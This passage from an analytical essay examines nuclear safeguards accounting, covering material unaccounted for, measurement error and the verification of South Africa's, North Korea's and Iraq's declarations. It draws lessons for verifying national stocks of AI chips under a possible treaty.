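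Frequent balances also do little to detect slow theft. Sandia National Laboratories describes work by the statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech, who found that when the pattern of a slow loss is unknown, the best test over a fixed period is a single balance for the whole period. Splitting the year into months, or the plant into smaller areas, makes it easier to tell when and where a loss occurred, but it doesn't make a slow loss easier to detect and can make it harder.

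Bonner and colleagues simulated material losses using twelve monthly balances. In one plant, systematic errors tended to push every month's result in the same direction. A simple threshold test detected a loss concentrated in a single month 60% of the time. When a slightly larger total loss was spread evenly over the year, the same test detected it 7% of the time, and the best practical test 13%. In another plant, with ten times as much material in stock, the best test detected the slow loss 74% of the time. The slow loss was easier to detect there because an error in one month's closing stock returns with the opposite sign in the next month's balance, so these errors largely cancel over the year. How well inspectors can detect a slow loss therefore depends heavily on which errors dominate.

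The IAEA also uses seals on tanks, which can reveal that someone has drawn off plutonium solution, and cameras, which can monitor the spent fuel pool. Kuperman and colleagues consider these useful but no substitute for better accounts, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to cover. Bonner and colleagues note that a detection probability is harder to calculate for a camera than for a material balance. The same is true of process monitoring, which uses sensors to detect signs that a plant is running abnormally. Johnson also recommended random inspections at short notice, but according to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA had not put such extra measures into practice at Rokkasho as of 2014.

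An accident in Britain tested some of these remedies. In 2001, the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield and European inspectors had announced that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. A pipe later broke and leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel inside the plant, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Nobody noticed for eight months. Lyman takes this as evidence that the 2001 claim was a bluff. That seems fair, but the accounts still worked better than the other safeguards. Several safety detectors were faulty, and the first warning came from the plutonium accounting staff, who noticed an odd difference between the amount that should have arrived in the spent fuel and the amount they had measured.

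### Shipper-receiver differences

The Thorp accountants noticed a shipper-receiver difference, which is the amount that the sender states for a shipment minus the amount that the receiver measures. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), the receiver first records the sender's figure, then measures the material and reports an adjustment. The adjustment becomes part of the book inventory, so it is not part of the MUF. If 10 kg disappears on the road, the receiving plant can adjust its books by 10 kg and still report a MUF of zero, so inspectors have to examine these differences separately.

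The best-known gap in Japan was between the amount of plutonium calculated to be in spent fuel and the amount measured at the Tokai reprocessing plant. A reactor operator can't weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel, so it calculates the amount with a computer model of what happened in the reactor. Tokai measured the plutonium only after chopping up and dissolving the fuel. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report on the accounts at Tokai by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, put the accumulated difference between 1977 and September 2002 at 206 kg, or about 26 significant quantities.

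The ministry found that the gap arose because the reactor models were inaccurate, the plant had underestimated how much plutonium stuck to the discarded metal tubes that had held the fuel, and some plutonium had decayed in storage. It then revised the gap to 59 kg. Of the other 147 kg, it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to decay and 12 kg to the metal tubes. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry blamed a computational error and ruled out theft. Lyman was sceptical of such exact figures, since the plutonium in waste is among the hardest to measure.

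In January 2003, the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, as UN News reported in *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The balance alone can't have justified that confidence, because the accounts would look the same whether the remaining 59 kg was a measurement error or a theft. It was about 0.8% of the 7 tonnes of plutonium that had passed through the plant, so an ordinary systematic error could easily explain it, but it was also enough for seven bombs.

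### Plutonium in the pipes and in the waste

A different plant at Tokai, which made reactor fuel from plutonium, had a real MUF problem. Plutonium powder stuck to the inside of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handled it, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the measurement couldn't rule out that someone had taken 8 kg.

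The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, but the operator refused. The Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the dispute public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing the old equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues note that this could still exceed one significant quantity. Reaching that figure also took over two years, while the IAEA aimed to detect such a loss within a month.

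Operators can also underestimate how much plutonium is stuck in their equipment. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. The clean-up crews had collected 22 kg by 2009 and thought the total might reach 39 kg. Finding the plutonium was reassuring in one sense, but the plant's accounts had been wrong by more than a significant quantity for years without anyone knowing.

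The largest published gap is in the U.S. government's accounts of its own weapons material. The Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* updates a 1996 report on the country's first fifty years of plutonium. According to the 1996 figures, the accumulated inventory difference, the American term for MUF, was 2.8 tonnes by 1994, or 350 significant quantities. That was 2.5% of all the plutonium the United States had produced.

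Much of the uncertainty is in Y, the removals, because nobody measured the early waste well. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* estimates that American weapons plants discarded 12.7 tonnes of plutonium between 1944 and 2009, while the official estimate in 1996 was 3.4 tonnes. The two figures cover different periods, so some of the difference may be plutonium that was still in stock in 1994. But if the official figure was too low by the full 9.3 tonnes and nothing else changed, the error would be larger than the 2.8-tonne gap. The gap would become minus 6.5 tonnes, meaning that the United States had more plutonium than its records implied.

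Small gaps are routine. CNIC's *Data: Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory*, from a Japanese citizens' group, lists 1.0 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) for 2004 between ordinary entries for waste and radioactive decay. According to the IAEA's handbook, MUF is an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, and is not in itself a sign of diversion. None of the gaps at Tokai, Cadarache or the American plants has turned out to be a theft, but any of them could have hidden the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb.

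### Countable items

All of these plants handle material in bulk, as powders and liquids, and the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF from any such plant. It expects a MUF of zero where the material stays in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Counting items involves no measurement error, so sigma-MUF is zero and inspectors can't ignore even a small gap. If the books list 200 assemblies and the inspectors count 199, someone has to explain the missing one. The U.S. Department of Energy gives an accounting mistake as a typical explanation.

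Packaged AI chips are items in this sense, so their MUF should be zero. Shipper-receiver differences should also be zero, since the seller and the buyer can both count the chips. If chips are missing, a good ledger will list their serial numbers, and inspectors can ask who last had them. A gap in a bulk account can't be traced this way, because nobody can say which 30 kg of plutonium is missing.

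Sigma-MUF would not help much with the gaps that do occur. An IAEA statistical manual (1982) distinguishes an error, where the measured value differs from the true one, from a mistake, where someone reports a value that differs from the measured one. The statistics apply to errors, on the assumption that the data contain no mistakes. In a chip ledger, nearly every discrepancy would be a mistake, a paperwork delay or a lie. None of these has a known standard deviation, so inspectors would have to check each discrepancy individually.

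Chip manufacture is more like a bulk process, because a varying share of the dies on each wafer fail. Suppose a factory cuts a million dies and reports that 800,000 work. If 820,000 actually worked, it could secretly sell the other 20,000 and record them as scrap. An inspector who knew only that yields at similar factories vary by a few per cent would have no reason to object. But if the factory had to keep its failed dies, inspectors could check that there were 200,000 and test a sample to see whether they had really failed. Losses in chipmaking are therefore a problem mainly when nobody counts the scrap. Inspectors cannot check plutonium stuck in a pipe this way.

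The distinction also depends on who does the accounting. Chips can be counted, but an analyst who estimates a country's stock from company revenues is not counting them. If the analyst assumes an average price that is 5% too low, every quarter's estimate will be about 5% too high, and adding more quarters won't cancel the error. Such estimates need an error margin, as plutonium measurements do. In the earlier example, the records implied 155,000 chips and the state declared 140,000. Under the 3.3-sigma rule, reliably detecting that 15,000-chip gap would require a sigma of no more than about 4,500 chips, or 3% of the expected total.

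### Cheating the balance

The IAEA lists several ways an operator could conceal a diversion. The simplest is diversion into material unaccounted for (MUF), in which the operator keeps honest records but takes less than the alarm threshold, so that the loss is attributed to measurement error. This is impossible with a ledger that tracks chips by serial number, but possible with a national estimate that has a wide margin of error.

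An operator could also falsify the records, by overstating shipments and waste or understating receipts, so that the books balance and the MUF is near zero. Burr and colleagues explain that inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of items, take the average difference between their results and the operator's, and multiply it by the number of items in the plant. If the operator has 1,000 containers and the inspectors find an average of 0.03 kg less per container than declared, the declared stock is probably about 30 kg too high, and they correct the MUF accordingly. The inspectors' MUF is harder to fake than the operator's but less precise, because the correction adds sampling and measurement errors.

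A cruder trick is possible with items. The IAEA's list includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies so that the count comes out right. The non-working servers in the Super Micro indictment would be the same trick with chips. Counting is therefore perfectly accurate only if the inspector is sure what the objects are.

### Facilities that nobody declared

Material unaccounted for (MUF) covers only material at sites the operator has declared to inspectors. A secret plant has no books and no measured stock, so it has no MUF. Even a declared plant can process undeclared material without affecting its material balance if it records neither the input nor the output.

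The IAEA concentrated on declared plants until the early 1990s, when the discovery of undeclared ones forced it to look at whole countries. In 1993 it began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states give inspectors more information and wider access. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that even the protocol would not ensure the discovery of every secret activity. According to an August 2012 statement on Iran, which Kuperman and colleagues quote, the agency could still verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but could give no credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material.

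A chip balance misses less where the import figure comes from foreign sellers' records, because chips bought for a secret data centre would still add to the state's expected holdings. Neither kind of test would detect chips made in a secret factory.

Nuclear and chip accounting both depend on a first count. After a safeguards agreement takes effect, a state has about a month or two to send the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material, which supplies the beginning physical inventory (PB) for the first balance. An omission from that report carries over into later balances, as would an omission from the opening stock of chips. To check the initial report, inspectors need evidence from before the accounts began, which they had to seek out in South Africa and North Korea.

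## How South Africa's and North Korea's first declarations were tested

When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, it had spent well over a decade enriching uranium in plants that no international inspector monitored. Its first declaration listed the nuclear material it held on 30 September 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to find out whether the list was complete. North Korea's first declaration, in May 1992, included less than 100 grams of separated plutonium. In both countries, inspectors had to work out how much material the plants had produced before inspections began.

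### Rebuilding South Africa's enrichment

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium (the feed) into a small product stream with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a large waste stream (the tails) with a lower one. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so inspectors can draw up a material balance for that isotope alone. The amount in the feed, minus the amount in the tails and any losses, should equal the amount in the product.

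For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235. If a plant enriches part of it to 90% uranium-235 and the tails contain 0.456%, the tails hold about 4.55 kg of uranium-235 and the product should hold the other 2.56 kg.

South Africa's weapons uranium came from the Y-plant, a pilot plant that made highly enriched uranium between 1978 and 1989. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team of senior safeguards staff reconstructed its output. South Africa first offered the plant's operating records. The team wanted more and obtained the accounting records, the electricity consumption since 1980, a history of imports and other movements of uranium, and the operator's own figures for material unaccounted for. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of these dated back to the mid-1970s.

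The team checked a random selection of the records for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen. It audited the plants that had turned the enriched uranium into metal and fuel, to see whether the amounts they had received matched the declared stock. It also analysed many samples of enriched and depleted uranium. But South Africa wouldn't name its foreign suppliers, so the team never saw the shipping documents for imported uranium. Some of that uranium had been feed for the Y-plant, so South Africa could have used an unrecorded delivery to make bomb material that didn't appear in its records.

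The records agreed with each other and with the declared production, but the team reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance at the Y-plant and another at the Z-plant, a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel for power stations. The team ignored the operator's figures for material unaccounted for because they were too uncertain.

### A gap in the waste

The IAEA's reports don't give the size of the gap, but Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated it, mostly from figures that South African officials had released. The Y-plant left about 370,600 kg of tails, with an average uranium-235 content of 0.456%. The standard deviation was 0.071 percentage points, so the error in the tails' total uranium-235 was about 263 kg. Twice this error is 526 kg, which South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, the plant's operator,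 had said was over five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred that the highly enriched uranium contained roughly 88 to 105 kg less uranium-235 than the balance predicted, though he allowed that the gap could be smaller.

That is about four significant quantities. But on its own, the balance was almost useless as a test for hidden material. By the 3.3-sigma rule, it could reliably detect only losses of about 870 kg or more, and Cochran calculated that all the plant's highly enriched uranium for weapons should have contained only 758 kg.

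Depleted uranium was worth little, so the plant's managers had seen no reason to measure it carefully. Stumpf (1995), who headed the corporation, explained that nobody had mixed the contents of the tails cylinders evenly or analysed them accurately, although the cylinders held far more uranium-235 than the highly enriched uranium did. According to Cochran, workers had filled the cylinders in layers, and the uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the plant's life. A sample from one layer could therefore differ greatly from the rest. If the true average was about 0.48% instead of 0.456%, the gap would disappear, but Cochran warned that a better measurement could just as easily widen it.

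The team returned to South Africa four more times. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reports that consulting officials and looking more closely at particular periods when the Y-plant was running or shut down substantially reduced the plant's discrepancy. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three current and former agency officials, write in *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* that the records of highly enriched uranium recovered after the plant closed were especially helpful.

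The team also estimated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made. It used thousands of operating records, which showed how many separating units were working each day and what went in and came out, and technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's process. The declared amount was consistent with the estimated capacity. This was a useful second test, but it still relied on records that South Africa had supplied.

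The Z-plant's discrepancy had a more definite explanation. When inspectors modelled the plant's daily operation, they found a period in which the operating records showed much more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounting records did. The records alone could not show which set was right, but samples of the stored tails supported the operating records. Von Baeckmann and colleagues explain that the accounts had used inaccurate nominal values for the tails, while the operating records were closer to the actual transfers. Correcting the accounts removed most of the discrepancy.

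### The weapons programme comes to light

On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled a small nuclear arsenal. It had completed six bombs and begun a seventh. Two members of the IAEA team were at the country's main nuclear site that day, still working on the discrepancies.

The team had earlier visited one of the programme's sites without recognising it. In 1992 it had asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari desert, where it found a corrugated metal building that the air force supposedly used as a store and workshop. The team took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. That was correct, since South Africa had never carried out a test, but it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for one. Stumpf says a corrugated iron shed, apparently the same building, stood over one of the shafts. According to von Baeckmann and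 colleagues, South African officials had readily arranged the visit while claiming not to know exactly what had gone on there.

Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention its nuclear weapons, because the treaty applies only from the date a state joins. When it joined, South Africa was dismantling the last of the weapons, and by early September 1991 it had melted down all their uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. The first declaration could therefore list the uranium without explaining what it had been used for. A state could likewise declare all its chips truthfully without revealing what it had trained on them.

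The disclosure gave inspectors a second set of records, from Armscor, the state arms company that had built most of the bombs. They could compare the amount of highly enriched uranium that the corporation recorded sending to Armscor with the amount that came back. The IAEA concluded that all of it had returned and was under safeguards when the agreement took effect. This conflicts with the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, which suggests that the production figures matched because inspectors added previously unreported uranium from the weapons. The IAEA's account seems more reliable because it rests on an audit of the transfers.

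The weapons records were also incomplete. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, and officials had finished destroying most of its classified documents the day before de Klerk's speech.

In 1992 the IAEA said it had "found no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete. In 1993 it said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the Y-plant's enriched and depleted uranium was consistent with its feed, and that the plant could have produced the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. It did not call the declaration complete in either statement, which seems right given how poorly the plant had measured its tails. In its statement for 2010, the agency concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use. That conclusion also required the Additional Protocol, which South Africa adopted only in 2002, so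 the delay doesn't mean that inspectors were still concerned about the old discrepancy.

### Samples that did not match

North Korea said it had separated its plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from a reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. Inspectors sampled the plutonium, the waste, and residues inside the gloveboxes where staff had handled the purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how these samples contradicted the declaration.

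One method dated reprocessing by measuring americium-241. Reprocessing removes americium from plutonium, and more then builds up as plutonium-241 slowly decays, so the amount shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The glovebox samples pointed to separate reprocessing campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another method compared the product with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a working reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium, so the plutonium in product and waste from the same fuel should have the same share. The shares in North Korea's samples differed, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel as well. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, told the UN Security Council that the product and waste were like "two gloves which don't match" and that there should be another pair somewhere (IAEA, 1993). The isotopes also suggested that the fuel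 had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, and so contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had not properly allowed for uneven irradiation in the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the glovebox measurements.

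The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing, because an isotope ratio is the same in a gram as in a kilogram. The extra plutonium might amount to only a few tens of grams if it came from the fuel of a small research reactor, or several kilograms if it came from the larger Yongbyon reactor.

Albright estimated how much plutonium the second case could involve. The larger reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough for operators to remove at least half of its 50 tonnes of fuel. Judging by the isotopes in the samples, each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium, so the removed fuel could have held 7 to 14 kg. He thought North Korea, which had declared 0.1 kg, might have separated 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs.

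### Refused access and lost evidence

The volume of waste could have shown whether North Korea had separated kilograms of plutonium or only tens of grams. Blix told the Security Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, 6 to 13 kg would have left 1,200 to 2,600 cubic metres, while a few tens of grams would have left less than 20.

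Satellite pictures showed two probable waste sites at Yongbyon that North Korea had not declared. Someone had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a building near the reprocessing plant whose lower storey had been hidden behind banked earth. Two IAEA officials visited that building in September 1992, before the agency received the pictures, and saw only one storey, with military equipment inside.

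The agency asked to go back and take samples. North Korea refused, saying that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, a power it had never used against an undeclared site. Its governing board backed the demand, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the board's finding that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone into weapons. It puts the missing plutonium only at "grams or kilograms".

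In 1994 North Korea destroyed another source of evidence. It claimed that nearly all the fuel in the larger Yongbyon reactor had been there since 1986, which would mean that little plutonium could have been removed from the reactor. The agency wanted to test a few hundred of the roughly 7,700 rods, chosen from known positions in the core. Operators unloaded almost all the rods in less than a month and offered samples from the storage pond instead. Albright reports that inspectors rejected the offer because they would not know where in the core each rod had been.

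A deal with the United States that October froze the plants but delayed access to the waste sites for at least five years. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, concludes that Washington had decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as North Korea separated no more. At the end of 1995 the agency still could not verify the declaration. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* later described an extra 5 to 10 kg of plutonium from the early 1990s as neither proved nor disproved.

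Some evidence may survive in the reactor. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021) describes how trace isotopes build up in the reactor's graphite as neutrons pass through. The ratios of these isotopes indicate the reactor's total neutron exposure and therefore roughly how much plutonium it has ever made. Inspectors would need access to take samples and would have to subtract production since 1994. The graphite can't show how much of the plutonium North Korea separated or where it went.

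### Why the larger gap caused less alarm

South Africa's gap was probably much larger than the minimum North Korea could have been hiding, even when both are measured in significant quantities. Yet the IAEA accepted South Africa's declaration and reported North Korea to the Security Council. South Africa's gap was well within measurement error, and it shrank when inspectors asked about it. Measurement error couldn't easily explain why the evidence pointed to three campaigns in North Korea when the government had declared one, and the government refused visits that might have resolved the discrepancy.

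South Africa had invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place", within reason, and had given them thousands of operating records, while North Korea handed over few. But almost everything the agency used in South Africa came from the government it was checking, which had recently hidden a nuclear arsenal. The physical evidence there was too imprecise to rule out a hidden stock. Confidence in the result therefore rests largely on how hard it would be to forge fifteen years of daily records that agree with each other, with the plant's electricity use and with samples of its uranium. In North Korea, the physical evidence was good enough to show that the declaration was false, even without honest records, but not to establish what a correct one would have said.

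### What chips would leave behind

| Nuclear evidence | What it tested | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Daily plant records and electricity use | How much the plant could have made | Foundry logs, machine hours, electricity use |
| Tails | How much uranium-235 went into the product | Failed dies, if the factory keeps them |
| Records of transfers to and from Armscor | Whether all the weapons uranium came back | Sales ledgers and delivery records |
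| Americium in gloveboxes | When someone separated the plutonium | None, apart from dates the maker recorded |
| Plutonium in product and waste | Whether both came from the same fuel | None |
| Isotopes in reactor graphite | How much plutonium the reactor ever made | None |

Inspectors could reconstruct a chip factory's past output much as they did the Y-plant's. They would estimate how many wafers its machines could have processed, compare that with the production logs, and check both against purchases of materials. The Z-plant's faulty accounts are a reason to check engineers' logs as well as the finance department's books, since the books might assume a standard yield instead of recording how many dies actually worked. Inspectors were lucky that South Africa had kept its old records. Governments negotiating a chip treaty could avoid relying on luck by ordering companies to preserve their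 records before the negotiations finish.

Physical evidence would be much weaker for AI chips. Testing a chip can show what it is and whether it works, but not how many others the factory made. If a maker numbers its chips in sequence, a sample of serial numbers can give a rough total, as Allied analysts found with German tanks in the Second World War. But the maker chooses the numbers, so a state planning to cheat could skip some or start a second series. Swabbing an empty server room would not show that 5,000 chips had once run there. The power supply and cooling equipment might show how many chips the room could have held, just as the Yongbyon reactor's size limited how much plutonium it could have made.

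A state that hid chips and destroyed its own records might therefore leave no physical evidence like the plutonium in North Korea's gloveboxes. The best independent evidence would probably be its foreign suppliers' records. South Africa kept such records out of the investigation by refusing to name its suppliers. When investigating Iraq, inspectors went directly to the suppliers.

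## How Iraq's declarations were tested against suppliers' records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check the declarations. Until July 1995 Iraq denied that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM helped to end that denial by asking foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq.

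### Seventeen missing tonnes

Growth medium is the nutrient powder in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, but a weapons plant needs tonnes. According to a history published by FAS, an association of American scientists, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance of the medium and equipment Iraq had acquired. This strengthened its suspicion that Al Hakam, a supposedly civilian factory, made biological agents. That December, UNSCOM asked several governments for details of sales. JTA, a Jewish news agency, relays a newspaper report that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of medium in the 1980s.

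By early 1995 UNSCOM knew that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium. Iraq still had about 22 tonnes, so 17 were missing. Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but it had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg, an odd size for that purpose. Iraq had papers to support its story, but UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) explains that Iraqi officials had used Kimadia, a state medical supplier, as cover. Their documents recorded the missing medium as sent to hospitals in outlying regions where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace it.

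In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to show a legitimate use for these materials, and that there was a high risk it had used them to make biological agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied making weapons. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) reported that the information Iraq handed over dealt especially with the 17 tonnes. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan in August. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

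The missing medium was 44% of the known imports, far too much to blame on spillage or careless bookkeeping. UNSCOM also had evidence that Iraq had obtained, or tried to obtain, everything else it needed to make the agents. The gaps that caused problems later were much smaller.

### Accounts that balanced too well

Iraq then had to explain what it had done with the medium. Its 1997 declaration gave these figures, in kilograms, for the four main components. The last column is UNSCOM's estimate of the minimum amount missing.

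| Component | Imported | Used | Lost | Left in 1991 | Missing, according to UNSCOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Iraq's figures balance to within a kilogram, which is suspicious in itself because honest accounts of bulk material seldom balance so closely. Apart from a report for 1990, Iraq had no production records. It had estimated how much agent it made and calculated from that how much medium it must have used. UNSCOM thought Iraq had chosen the figure of 705 kg for lost peptone to make the totals balance. Iraq said thieves had taken most of the peptone from a school where staff had stored it during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe no medium had ever been there.

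UNSCOM called the imports "the only fixed point" in the balance. It started with the imports it knew about and subtracted what Iraq said it had used or lost and what inspectors had destroyed. For peptone, it rejected Iraq's claim that some had been stolen. Its estimate can be roughly reproduced. Orders that Iraq had left out add at least 100 kg to the 1,500 kg it declared. Subtracting the 45 kg used and the 470 kg that inspectors may have destroyed leaves 1,085 kg. If UNSCOM had accepted the theft claim, only about 400 kg would have been unaccounted for.

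Delivery dates also helped test Iraq's declarations. Iraq had said that a fermenter at Taji stood idle from April to July 1988 because it had no growth medium. But UNSCOM knew of more than 600 kg of undeclared medium imports, some of which had arrived before May. Iraq acknowledged this medium only in February 2003, when it said it had counted the medium in the quantity lost.

The missing amounts in the table add up to about 2.2 tonnes. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by the commission that replaced UNSCOM, puts total imports at about 43 tonnes, so the gap was about 5%. But a kilogram of yeast extract is enough to grow 50 litres of anthrax, so the missing 520 kg could have produced 26,000 litres, three times as much as Iraq had declared. UNMOVIC thought Iraq might have made an extra 7,000 litres, which would have required only 140 kg, or 2% of the yeast extract.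 Inspectors could not rule that out. They had found many of the containers already opened and some mislabelled, and UNMOVIC concluded that more questions about yeast extract would not make the balance more precise.

A small gap in a chip balance would matter less in this respect. If 2% of a state's chips were missing, it would have hidden about 2% of its computing capacity, or more if the missing chips were its most powerful.

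### The Air Force document

The hardest figure to establish for chemical bombs was how many Iraq had used. Iraq had made or bought more than 30,000 bombs for chemical or biological use between 1983 and 1990 and dropped many of them in its war with Iran. To work out how many should have been left in 1991, inspectors had to subtract the number dropped, and they depended on Iraq for that number.

In July 1998, UNSCOM inspectors found a document at Iraq's Air Force headquarters that listed the bombs Iraq had used in wartime. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and kept it, despite demands from the Security Council. The inspectors had seen enough to know that it listed about 6,000 fewer bombs than Iraq had declared as used. By March 2003, UNMOVIC had received the document and put the difference at 6,526.

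The document therefore added 6,526 bombs to the expected stock, although nobody had found any extra bombs. UNSCOM said the document invalidated the starting point for all its accounting of the chemical weapons left in 1991. Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the list in 1995 and had left out three airbases whose records were lost in 1991. If so, aircraft from those bases might have dropped the missing bombs. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation in March 2003 and wanted to know who the officer was and where to find him.

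Similarly, a log of scrapped chips that omitted three data centres would make it look as if the state had kept the chips from those centres. Iraq also made an innocent explanation harder to believe by seizing the document.

### Suppliers who did not answer

UNSCOM's best result was for missiles. Iraq said it had imported 819 of them, and a single foreign supplier gave inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. Iraq's documents recorded that it had fired 686 in wars, training and tests, which other sources partly confirmed. Inspectors watched another 48 being destroyed. Iraq had secretly destroyed the other 85, and inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83. UNSCOM was satisfied that it had effectively accounted for 817 missiles.

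This is encouraging for chips, which also have serial numbers. But a supplier's records cover only what it sold. An Iraqi inventory also listed seven missiles that Iraq had built itself, and UNSCOM never found any remains of them.

UNSCOM got much less help with chemical weapons. It could not verify purchases of several thousand tonnes of ingredients, including several hundred tonnes for the nerve agent VX, because foreign suppliers had not sent the information it requested. Suppliers of artillery shells and rockets did not provide their figures either, and they had also sold Iraq similar munitions for conventional use. In 1994 Iraq handed over a handwritten list of the letters of credit that had paid for its chemical programme. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, quotes UNSCOM's complaint that some descriptions of the goods were too general and that it was hard to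 get answers from supplier governments.

Some governments might have struggled to answer even if they had wanted to. Britain's trade ministry told Parliament that it did not compile records of exports by destination (Hansard, 1998). To find all its old licences for growth medium, officials would have had to search paper files, at what the government considered disproportionate cost. From October 1996, a new UN mechanism monitored such exports as they happened. Hansard records nine British licences for growth medium after that date, and the government notified the inspectors of every one. It seems much better for sellers to report each shipment at the time than to reconstruct their sales years later, when staff have left and a scandal has given the sellers reasons to keep quiet.

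### From a gap on paper to a reason for war

By March 2003, anthrax was the most alarming item. Iraq had declared 8,445 litres, of which about 3,400 remained after it filled its weapons. UNMOVIC calculated that two plants could have made another 7,000 litres in the first half of January 1991, and it had other information pointing to a similar amount. Added to the 3,400 litres left over, this came to roughly 10,000 litres. Iraq said it had destroyed its leftover anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC found this hard to believe, because Iraq was then cleaning up the site in case inspectors came and was unlikely to have brought anthrax back there from the field. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had survived and might still exist.

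That conclusion goes further than the evidence. UNMOVIC had good reasons to doubt that Iraq destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam that summer. But Iraq could have destroyed it somewhere else or at another time, and UNMOVIC offered no direct evidence that anyone had kept it.

The United States and its allies invaded later that month. They sent the Iraq Survey Group to search the country, and in 2004 it reported finding no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining biological agents by 1992, although the group couldn't document all of this.

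The inspectors' sums could still be right, but much of the evidence of where the material had gone was missing, because the government had destroyed weapons in secret and, by its own account, most of the paperwork. Other figures, such as the amount of medium in failed batches, were guesses. Iraq's lies also made the accounts worse. Inspectors had hoped to use the shortfall recorded in the false Kimadia papers to work out how much medium the weapons programme had consumed. In July 1998 Iraq said that some medium had stayed at Al Hakam, so the shortfall no longer measured consumption.

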